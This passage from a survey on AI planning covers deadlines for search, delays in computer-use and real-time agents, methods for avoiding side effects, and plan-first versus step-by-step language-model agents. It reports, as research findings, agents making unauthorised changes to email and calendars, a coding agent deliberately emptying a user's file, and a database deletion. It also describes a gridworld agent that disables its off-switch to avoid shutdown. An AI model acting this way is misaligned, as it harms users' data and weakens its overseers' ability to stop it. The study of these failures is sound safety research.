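Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and in their experiments an exact calculation was practical only with two searches, so they developed faster approximations. One method, Max-LET, takes each unfinished plan in turn, schedules its known actions as late as possible, fits the searches around them, and chooses the plan with the highest chance of success. A simpler method allocates search time as if the agent were not going to act, and starts an action only when waiting longer would make the plan too late.

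Elboher and colleagues tested these methods on the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. They solved 10,000 puzzles to measure typical search and solution lengths, then used these statistics to simulate deadlines. When moves were quick, most methods were likely to succeed. When each move took two or three times as long, methods that had to complete a plan before acting did worse, while methods that could act during the search did much better. Max-LET was among the most successful, and one version of it was fast enough for practical use. The simpler method succeeded slightly less often but ran orders of magnitude faster.

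These experiments simulated the progress of a search from statistics and didn't control a real planner. A real planner would have to estimate its remaining search time while running, which Elboher and colleagues leave to future work.

### Delays in computer-use agents

Language-model agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard are often slow. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed two such agents on 39 desktop tasks from OSWorld and found that calls to language models caused most of the delay. Leading agents also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These delays matter more in longer tasks, such as those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld.

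*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured many agents on identical virtual machines and varied their *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it acts. Some of this text isn't planning, in the sense of predicting the results of actions, but it affects total time in the same way.

Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning effort from low to medium cut its average time per task from 492 seconds to 268 and raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%. The model generated over twice as much text but needed an average of only 32.5 steps instead of 56. At low effort, it often repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

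In the same comparison, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, but medium effort took 250 seconds instead of 127. Low effort was already enough for these tasks. On the harder tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, medium effort raised the same model's score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort then added 0.2 percentage points and took 49% longer.

An agent can also save time by deciding on several actions at once. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting took 127 seconds per task when it could send several actions in one response, and 183 seconds when it had to send them one at a time. It scored 91.6% either way. A group of actions is in effect a short plan that the agent carries out without looking at the screen between actions, so it works only if the agent correctly predicts what the earlier ones will do.

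When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time the computer needed to process actions and return screenshots from about 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, GPT-6 Astra at low effort took longer to finish each task, 99 seconds instead of 89.5. Screenshots now arrived before the programs had reacted. In one case the agent opened the "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it yet, and 5.8 seconds later asked for a new one. Waiting about a tenth of a second for the window would have been enough, but the agent didn't take the faster computer into account.

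### Environments that do not wait

A desktop program usually waits for the next click, so a slow agent can still complete the task, but an auction or a moving car continues while the agent plans. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 30 web tasks and 20 games in which delay can cause failure, such as winning a live auction or steering a moving snake to food. The highest success rate was 44%.

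To separate slow decisions from bad ones, they ran six of the models under three clocks. With the *paused clock*, the environment stops while the model thinks. With the *wall clock*, it keeps running for as long as the model actually takes. With the *token clock*, it advances one second for every 64 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) the model generates. A model that generates 640 tokens before acting therefore acts ten seconds late, however fast its computer is. The table gives the success rates of two models at high reasoning effort.

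| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models could do most of the tasks if the environment waited. Faster computers would recover only part of the loss, because success was also much lower under the token clock, which doesn't depend on hardware speed. More reasoning improved the results of all six models under the paused clock, but had mixed effects when time passed.

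Acting quickly was not enough either. One model, Jev 1.13, responded in less than a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Astra. In the games, people completed 72% and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, however, people completed only 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

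One remedy is to think and act at the same time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with longer planning. In three games, as the tasks became harder and the available time shorter, it did better than agents that only reacted or only planned.

Training can also teach an agent how long to think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the games Frogger and Snake. They measured time pressure by the number of tokens the model could generate before the game moved on. Agents trained in games that waited for them lost at least 97% of their reward when the game updated every 50 tokens, the highest pressure.

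Schneider and colleagues then made three changes to the training. The games no longer waited for the model, the model received new observations while it was still reasoning, and the time pressure increased gradually. The table shows the reward on the kinds of Snake task used in training. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Training | Update every 200 tokens | Every 100 | Every 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
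| The game waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game does not wait | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradually increasing pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

New observations helped most when the model had 200 tokens, which gave it enough time to use them. Without new observations, it could reason carefully about a position that had already changed. Under higher time pressure, most of the further gain came from starting slowly and speeding up.

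The fully trained agent also did better than AgileThinker. However, the comparison puts AgileThinker at a disadvantage, because Schneider and colleagues built their version of it on the model they had trained in games that waited for the agent to act.

They also trained an agent to act without any reasoning. Time pressure had no effect on it, but it earned little reward. Even with an update every 50 tokens, room for only a sentence or two, the agents that had learned to reason under time pressure did at least as well as the one that didn't reason. These results come from two simple games and one small model, so the right amount of reasoning may be quite different for a robot or a web agent.

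## Can planning prevent undesired side effects?

A robot can reach its goal on time and within its resource limits but still break something on the way. Planning reliably prevents this only if the robot's model predicts the damage and its objective penalises it.

A goal describes only what the agent should bring about, so "be in the kitchen" doesn't mention the vase in the hall. In the notation of the maze, the goal set $G$ contains every state in which the robot is in the kitchen, including those in which the vase is broken. Breaking the vase therefore adds nothing to the cost that the planner minimises. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) quotes a warning from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an objective covering one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects".

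### Three ways to break a vase

Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen through the hall at a cost of 4, breaking the vase, or through the garden at a cost of 6, breaking nothing. In PDDL, the route through the hall might look like this:

```
(:action go-through-hall
  :precondition (at-front-door)
  :effect (and (not (at-front-door)) (in-kitchen)
               (not (vase-intact))
               (increase (total-cost) 4)))
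```

Without a penalty for breakage, the planner chooses the hall. With a penalty of $p$, the hall costs $4 + p$, so the planner chooses the garden only if $p$ is more than 2. If the vase breaks only one time in four, the expected cost of the hall is $4 + 0.25p$, and $p$ has to be more than 8.

Now delete the line `(not (vase-intact))`. The planner predicts that the vase will still be standing after either route, so the penalty never applies, whether it is 3 or 3 million. The same broken vase can therefore result from three different failures:

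| What went wrong | Vase in the model? | Penalty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner did not predict the breakage | No | Any | Add the vase to the model |
| It predicted the breakage but did not count it as bad | Yes | 0 | Penalise breakage |
| It counted the breakage as bad and accepted it | Yes | Between 0 and 2 | Raise the penalty above 2, if the vase is worth that much |

Planning alone fixes only an agent's failure to predict side effects. An agent that acts without planning may walk through the hall, never considering the vase, while a planner first predicts the consequences that its model covers. More search can't add a missing penalty for breaking the vase or correct one that is too low, because somebody has to decide how much the vase matters. Accepting the damage may also be the right choice. If the vase is worth 1 unit to its owner, the robot should go through the hall.

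An engineer can check whether the vase is missing from the model by setting a very high penalty for breaking it. If the planner still chooses the hall when the garden is open, the model isn't predicting the breakage.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that models of an open environment are inevitably incomplete. They give the example of an agent that dirties a rug missing from its model.

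### Rules against disturbing things, and rules for tidying up

If the model does contain the vase, the simplest protection is a rule. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot must not harm people even if they order it to. In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a software robot to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

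They propose two kinds of rule. The rule `dont-disturb(C)` forbids the agent ever to make the condition $C$ false. If $W_0$ is the initial state of the world and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th of $n$ actions, a plan obeys the rule if

$$W_0 \models C \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, n$$

where $W \models C$ means that $C$ is true in $W$. If $C$ covers many objects, the test applies to each one separately. The agent doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong. If the rule protects a person's private files and one of them is public from the start, the agent may leave that file public but must not expose any others. For this reason, `dont-disturb` rules can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing obeys them all.

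The weaker rule `restore(C)` lets the agent make $C$ false along the way, but the agent must make it true again by the end unless the goal requires $C$ to be false. For example, an agent that searches old mail may decompress the files as long as it compresses them again afterwards.

A `dont-disturb` rule overrides the goal, so if the agent can free disk space only by destroying documents, it must refuse the request. A `restore` rule has lower priority than the goal, so the agent does the task even when it knows that the only way to do it will leave a file decompressed.

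To enforce `dont-disturb`, the planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. For every effect of the action, it works out whether, and under what circumstances, the effect would break a rule. If it finds a threat, it has four possible responses:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage and the planner adds it.
- *Confront*: the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false. If pushing a table breaks the vase only when the vase is on it, the plan first takes the vase off.
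- *Evade*: the planner keeps the rule satisfied in another way.
- *Refuse*: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to the goal.

Suppose a rule requires every document to stay on the disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`. It can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because deletion always removes the file. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or refuse to delete the file and free the space in some other way.

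The planner enforces `restore` in two phases. It first plans for the goal without considering tidiness, then goes through the plan and adds a clean-up goal for every protected condition the plan changes. Clean-up steps can also make a mess, as when wiping the counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner checks those too. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons it and tries the next.

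This procedure can leave a mess that a better plan would have avoided. If two actions reach the goal and only one leaves a permanent stain, the planner may choose that one in the first phase and won't reconsider it in the second. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible.

They also assume that the agent has complete information and that only the agent changes the world. They recognise that some damage is part of the task, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A rule to break as few eggs as possible might force the planner to examine every plan.

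Later planners handle some absolute prohibitions more efficiently. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study conditions that must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to a forbidden one, so it can discard those states early.

### Counting what other agents can still do

The people who write these rules can't anticipate every side effect. One alternative is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts beyond those in the goal, but this treats moving a chair and breaking a vase as equally bad. Klassen and colleagues instead consider what a plan prevents other agents from doing afterwards.

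They say a plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could reach some goal of its own before the plan but can't afterward. A plan has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's particular way of reaching its goal stops working, even if another way remains. If a robot parks in a corridor, a colleague who has to walk round it suffers a policy side effect but not a goal side effect.

To compare plans, a modeller lists possible future goals, each with the agent $i$ that might pursue it and a weight $w$. The score of a plan $\pi$ is the total weight of the goals it blocks:

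$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{(g,\, i)\, \in\, \text{blocked}(\pi)} w(g, i)$$

The weights can express how important each goal is, or the probability that it is the next one anybody pursues. If they are probabilities, the plan with the lowest score gives the next agent the best chance of being able to reach its goal.

In Klassen and colleagues' main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right ones leaves only one goal blocked. The raccoon can then reach the fountain, though not by its usual path, so two of the animals' three original plans still fail.

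An ordinary cost-minimising planner can find such a plan if the problem is rewritten so that it includes the other agents' future:

1. The planner finds a way for the truck to reach its own goal, then saves a copy of the resulting state.
2. For each goal on the list, it either finds a plan with which the other agent reaches that goal, at no cost, or gives up and pays the goal's weight.
3. It restores the saved state before considering the next goal.

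The optimal plan blocks goals with the least total weight. In this version, the truck's own moves have zero cost, so the planner would accept any detour to keep a single goal achievable. In the vase example, it would choose the garden route even at a cost of 600, provided that somebody's listed goal needed the vase.

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the truck problem and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains. The table gives the number of goals blocked in four of the problems.

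| Problem | Goals on the list | Ordinary planning | Fewest facts changed | Fewest goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor tiles, first problem | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles, third problem | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage, third problem | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing fewer facts did not always help. In the first floor-tile problem, it reduced unrequested changes from six to two, but one of those two blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimising blocked goals worked better, but it took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, plus the time to rewrite the problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. Ordinary planning blocked no goals in most of the problems, so these results demonstrate the method but don't show how often it would be needed.

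The method covers only the period immediately after the plan, not what happens while several agents act at once. It also protects only the goals on the list, and protecting those may lead the agent to block other goals. The model must also be able to represent the damage, for instance by recording whether a vase is intact. People who write models by hand usually include only what the task needs. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete objectives may become an important problem for planners in future. Models learned from data could describe much more of the world, which would let a planner recognise more side effects, but it would still need a way to determine which ones matter.

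### Penalties for lost options

A planner can also do without a list of other people's goals and penalise any loss of options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's current state $s$ with a *baseline* state $s'$, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest case, $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss over all states $x$ in the set $S$:

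$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose a house has ten places the robot can be and one vase, intact or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20. After breaking it, the robot can reach only ten, so the penalty is the fraction of states lost, 10/20 = 0.5. The designer multiplies this penalty by a weight $\beta$. The garden route's reward is 2 lower, so the robot takes it if $0.5\beta$ is more than 2, which means $\beta$ has to be above 4.

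The penalty also grows with the damage. With two vases there are 40 states, and breaking both leaves only ten reachable, for a penalty of 30/40 = 0.75. A simpler test, which checks only whether the robot could return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break one vase therefore has no reason to spare the rest. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or push it aside, where it could still be moved. Either way, the agent could not restore the exact starting state. The agent trapped the box when penalized with the simpler test, but pushed it aside when penalized with relative reachability.

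The choice of baseline can lead the agent to interfere with other people. In another test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the person eating the sushi counted as a loss of options, so the agent took the dish off the belt. The agent left the sushi alone when Krakovna and colleagues changed the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

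But that baseline caused a problem on a second belt, where a vase was about to fall off and break and the agent earned a reward for removing it. With some versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt, because an intact vase counted as a difference from what would have happened without the agent. The remedy was to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that a single rescue doesn't keep adding to the penalty. Even this is unsuitable when doing nothing is dangerous. In a car on a winding road, letting go of the wheel would soon cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

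*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures options differently, using a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The method gives the agent a set of additional reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could do on each of them, compared with doing nothing. These functions don't have to describe what people want. The experiments used 30 randomly generated functions, and even five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds. Breaking expensive equipment, for example, makes many possible tasks harder, so it probably changes how well the agent could do on some of the random functions.

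One of Turner and colleagues' tests measures whether looking ahead helps. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and it can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. Comparing disabling the switch with leaving it alone just one step ahead shows little difference, because the agent would still be running in either case. In their example, a single additional reward gives the agent 1 for every step it stays on. With the weight they gave future rewards, looking one step ahead produces a penalty of 1, while comparing with the eventual shutdown produces a penalty of 250. The version without planning disabled the switch. The version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model left it alone, and also avoided the side effects in the other four tests.

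These penalties can also prevent useful change. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, which removed every remaining option. The agent would therefore receive a reward of 1 and a penalty equal to the penalty weight $\lambda$, so with $\lambda$ above 1 it never finished its task. The method also penalises gains in ability, because otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains as well as losses can impede desirable changes more than penalising losses alone.

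The right weight is hard to know in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent is running and gives mathematical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Relative reachability is also hard to compute. Its exact form compares every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds.

An agent doesn't always have the same options as others. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the object, but shorter agents can't.

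### Asking which changes are allowed

If the agent can't tell whether a change matters, it can ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) starts from the rule that the agent may change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, several boxes and several doors. The robot starts with the best plan that has no side effects, then asks whether certain changes would be acceptable.

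Since questions take up the user's time, the agent should choose them carefully. Suppose the robot may ask one question and has three options, where a lower score is better. Crossing the carpet scores 4, pushing a box aside scores 5, and taking a route that changes nothing scores 6. *Minimax regret* means choosing the question that, in the worst case, falls least short of what the best question would have achieved.

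If the robot asks about either the carpet or the box and the answer is no, it takes the route of cost 6. If it asked about the carpet, it loses at most 1 unit, because the user might have allowed it to move the box. If it asked about the box, it could lose 2 units, because the user might have allowed it to cross the carpet. It should therefore ask about the carpet. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) report in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* that their method finds such questions faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best earlier rule of thumb.

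This work assumed that the robot already knew a safe route. The follow-up *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* considers a building where every path to the switch affects something. The robot has to ask questions, such as whether it may move a particular box, and tries to find a permitted route, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

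Asking provides the judgement that planning lacks, but the agent must first predict the side effect. The robot can ask about the carpet only if its model includes the carpet and predicts that crossing it will leave dirt.

### Side effects in language-model agents

Language models are trained on text about vases, carpets and backups, so an agent built on one may have information about far more kinds of damage than a hand-written planning model contains. Recent tests measure how often such agents still change things they shouldn't.

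*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised, and a program compared them with the changes the agent made. For instance, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series might cancel the whole series. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and about half of those runs affected someone outside the workspace. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although Qwen completed slightly more tasks.

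Agents had the most trouble with ambiguous requests. If a user asked the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and there were two with that title, its instructions were to ask which one. Agents changed something without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. In the other tasks, they made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of all runs and in 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal. Agents also did worse when items were linked, such as a customer's email and an internal ticket about the same fault.

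These rates depend on which changes the researchers counted as undesired side effects. Three people who had not worked on the paper reviewed a sample of changes. There was a clear majority view on 78 of them, and it agreed with the program on 72, but some cases remained contested.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 150 shell-script tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench*. They made small, harmless-looking changes to existing tasks until an agent completed the task but also did damage. One program checked whether the agent had completed the task, and another checked for one particular kind of damage.

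| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the damage | Completed it without the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These percentages don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because the researchers selected tasks that had already led weaker models to cause damage. Reviewers also judged four of 25 sampled tasks invalid, for example because they thought a user might have expected the change. But the test does show that agents can complete a high percentage of tasks and still do a lot of damage.

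In one task, the agent had to write a script that appended one file to another and would still work if run twice. Its script emptied the source file after copying it, so that a second run would have nothing to append. The agent explained this in a comment, so it had predicted the effect and used it deliberately, but it didn't treat the loss of the user's file as a problem. Predicting the command's effects better wouldn't have helped. The agent needed a reason to preserve the file, and could then have made the script check whether it had already added the text.

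In other cases, the cause is harder to identify. An agent that forwards the wrong email may not have noticed the second one, or may have noticed it and decided to take the risk. The cause of the database deletion at Replit is similarly uncertain. Both benchmarks record what an agent changed rather than what it expected to change, so they can't measure how common each failure is. They also don't compare agents that plan with agents that act directly.

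*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two remedies on 115 tasks. The first was a policy of confirming before making changes. This reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of goals they achieved also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The second, which is closer to planning, had the agent produce a structured preview of each change before making it. The preview interfered less with the tasks, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of the models, Qwen 3.5 Plus.

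## Do language-model agents do better when they plan first?

An agent asked to preview a change predicts a single step. Developers can also have it write a plan for the whole task before acting. The benefit of this is hard to measure, because an agent that acts one step at a time may still be planning in the text it writes between steps.

### Two ways to build an agent

Many agents follow ReAct (short for "reason and act"), a pattern that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The agent writes a short thought, makes one tool call, reads the result and starts again. Yao and colleagues write that the thoughts "help the model induce, track, and update action plans" (quoted by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues). A thought may therefore cover several future steps or only the next action.

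In a *plan-then-execute* design, a model first writes a complete list of steps, and the same model or a cheaper one carries them out. If a step fails, the agent makes a new plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this design for well-defined tasks, and ReAct for tasks where each result determines the next step. For example, an agent comparing a laptop's price in five shops can list the five searches in advance and run them at once, but an agent investigating why a program crashes can't choose its third step until it has seen the result of the second.

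Both designs have weaknesses. A ReAct agent can get stuck repeating the same steps, and it sends the model the whole history of the task at every step, which becomes expensive. In a plan-then-execute design, the rest of the plan may be useless if an early step fails. Some developers combine the two by planning the main stages first and using ReAct within each stage.

### Whole plans against single actions

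Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared complete plans with step-by-step agents on 50 tasks in five domains. The standard domains are stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and delivering packages, and the new ones are distributing web traffic among servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten of the tasks are impossible, and the shortest plans for the other 40 have between 2 and 63 actions. The language models receive only a plain-English description, while a hidden PDDL model checks every action.

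Offline, a model reads the description and returns either a complete plan or a statement that the task is impossible. Online, an agent can use tools to look up the rules and the current state, and it takes actions one at a time. An impossible action, such as picking up a block with another on top, ends an online run and makes an offline plan invalid, so the model or agent has to get every action right the first time.

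The team tested four models with six prompts offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 runs. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. No other agent design did better than ReAct with any model.

| Model | Complete plan, simple prompt | Complete plan, best prompt | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
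| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o did best with a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which asks a model to reason through the problem before writing the plan. The gains from better prompts could be due to chance, since none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes and scores several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as the simple prompt and solved fewer tasks with three of the four models.

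As proved earlier, an online agent can copy an offline planner if the limit on calls leaves room for the plan. Every successful offline plan fit within that limit, so the online agents must have done worse because of how they worked.

The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although they had been instructed to check when unsure. About two thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action, and a check would have exposed most of these mistakes. But the lack of checking doesn't explain why offline planners did better, since they never check the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents did worse because they committed to each action before they had a complete plan. They did not test this by making an agent write out a full plan before acting.

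One agent design added a critic, the same model with a different prompt, to review each action before it was taken. The critic had only the information the agent had, and 66% of runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action, compared with 67% without the critic. Rejected proposals also counted as calls, so 15% of these runs reached the call limit, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend replacing the critic with a program that knows the rules and blocks impossible actions.

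### When the agent can start again

Ending the run after one impossible action stops an agent from learning from the error and trying something else, which is a main advantage of acting step by step. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient test. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 102 block-stacking problems, with 180 seconds for each. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan and a program checked it. If the plan was wrong, the model started again without learning what the error was. In the other version, the model carried out one action at a time in a simulator, saw the new state after each, and could return to the start at any time.

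The model solved 65 problems when it produced complete plans and 68 when it worked step by step. Göbel and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference of three problems could be due to chance. The step-by-step version used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem, about 255,000 compared with 45,000. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved 87 problems.

Strictly speaking, both versions plan, because the simulator is a perfect model and nothing in it has real consequences. They differ in whether the language model checks its plan at the end or after every step. Göbel and colleagues suggest that checking every step helped so little because the simulator confirms that an action was possible but doesn't show whether it brought the agent closer to the goal. An agent that writes software gets more useful feedback from a failed test, which can show where the fault is.

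### Recognising an impossible task

An agent exploring a small maze eventually learns that the goal is out of reach by running out of passages to try. A planner can find this out before it moves, which saves the effort and avoids any damage along the way. The language models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 runs (9%), and did about equally badly offline and online.

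Some obstacles were simple. In one delivery task, the destination city had no truck. More than half of the correct offline answers came from a single task, in which the robot had no free gripper and so could never pick up a ball. Online, about nine in ten agents that failed to recognise an impossible task kept going until they tried an impossible action.

The opposite mistake, claiming that no plan existed for a solvable task, occurred in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less reliable. In the step-by-step version of Göbel and colleagues' test, it gave up on six problems as unsolvable, but it solved four of them when it wrote complete plans.

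More recent models also have trouble deciding when not to act, which is a broader skill than recognising impossible tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and one it should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models scored 21 percentage points higher on the tasks they should carry out than on those they should decline. They were no better at declining tasks that would change something than at declining tasks that only asked for information.

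### Planning on assumptions or on observations

In the block-stacking and delivery tasks, an agent can look up every fact it needs. If facts are missing, it must either assume them or go and look. Huang, Cao and colleagues studied this choice with floor plans of nine rooms, where the agent knows which room contains a coin but not how the rooms connect (*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, 2026).

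A cautious agent plans using only the connections it has observed, much like a ReAct agent. It moves into an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. A bold agent assumes the missing connections and plans all the way to the coin, as in a plan-then-execute design. It makes a new plan only when the simulator rejects a move. Some bold agents also received statistics about the floor plans, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of them.

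The table gives the results for the model Gemini-3-Flash on 100 problems. The last agent starts boldly and becomes cautious after a certain number of failures.

| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Bold, without statistics | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Bold, with statistics | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Bold, then cautious, with statistics | 100% | 1.09 | 2.90 |

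Two other models gave similar results. With statistics, the bold agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious ones. Without statistics, they saved fewer calls and failed more often. Even with good statistics, a plan that relies on three independent connections, each 83% likely, is right only 57% of the time.

The better choice depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose each model call costs 1 unit and each failed attempt costs an extra $f$ units. The average costs per problem are then

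$$\text{cautious: } 4.43 + 0.09f \qquad \text{bold, with statistics: } 2.51 + 1.51f$$

The bold agent is cheaper only if $f$ is below about 1.35. Without statistics, the limit falls to about 0.29.

A failed attempt in the simulator only produces an error message, but in the real world it might jam a robot arm, place an order that nobody can cancel, or damage somebody's property. Such failures can be far worse than a model call, which favours the cautious agent. If failures are harmless but calls are slow or expensive, the bold agent is better, provided it has good statistics. Huang and colleagues give similar advice, but they tested it only in simulated worlds.

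The number of model calls also doesn't measure how far an agent travels. Huang and colleagues ran three simple search programs on the same floor plans, without a language model. With a complete map, a program needed 4.09 actions on average. Without a map, a program that always went to the nearest unvisited room it had seen needed 7.15, and one that invented the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin needed 13.60. An agent that plans through invented connections might therefore save model calls but use more of a robot's battery.

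The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having the statistics from the benefit of planning all the way to the goal. An agent could use them without planning that far, just to decide which door to try first. The statistics were exactly right for the test problems as a group, which is unusual in practice. When the bold models wrote their assumptions in PDDL for a conventional planner, they treated likely connections almost as facts, so wrong statistics could have misled them badly.

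Agents can use common sense in place of statistics. In a simulated household where agents had to find and move objects, the cautious version of the model DeepSeek-Flash made fewer failed attempts than the bold version (an average of 1.33 per task, compared with 2.83) but more calls (5.69, compared with 3.81).

### Steps that look good at first

An agent can also have all the facts and still choose badly because it looks only at the next step. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links in a network of facts. Suppose the agent must find the country where a film's director was born. Starting from the film, the link "country" looks promising, but it leads to the country where the film was made. The agent should instead follow "director" and then "birthplace".

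They describe an agent that reasons one step at a time as a *greedy policy*. In state $s$, it gives each action $a$ a score $\hat{u}(s, a)$ and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{u}(s, a)$$

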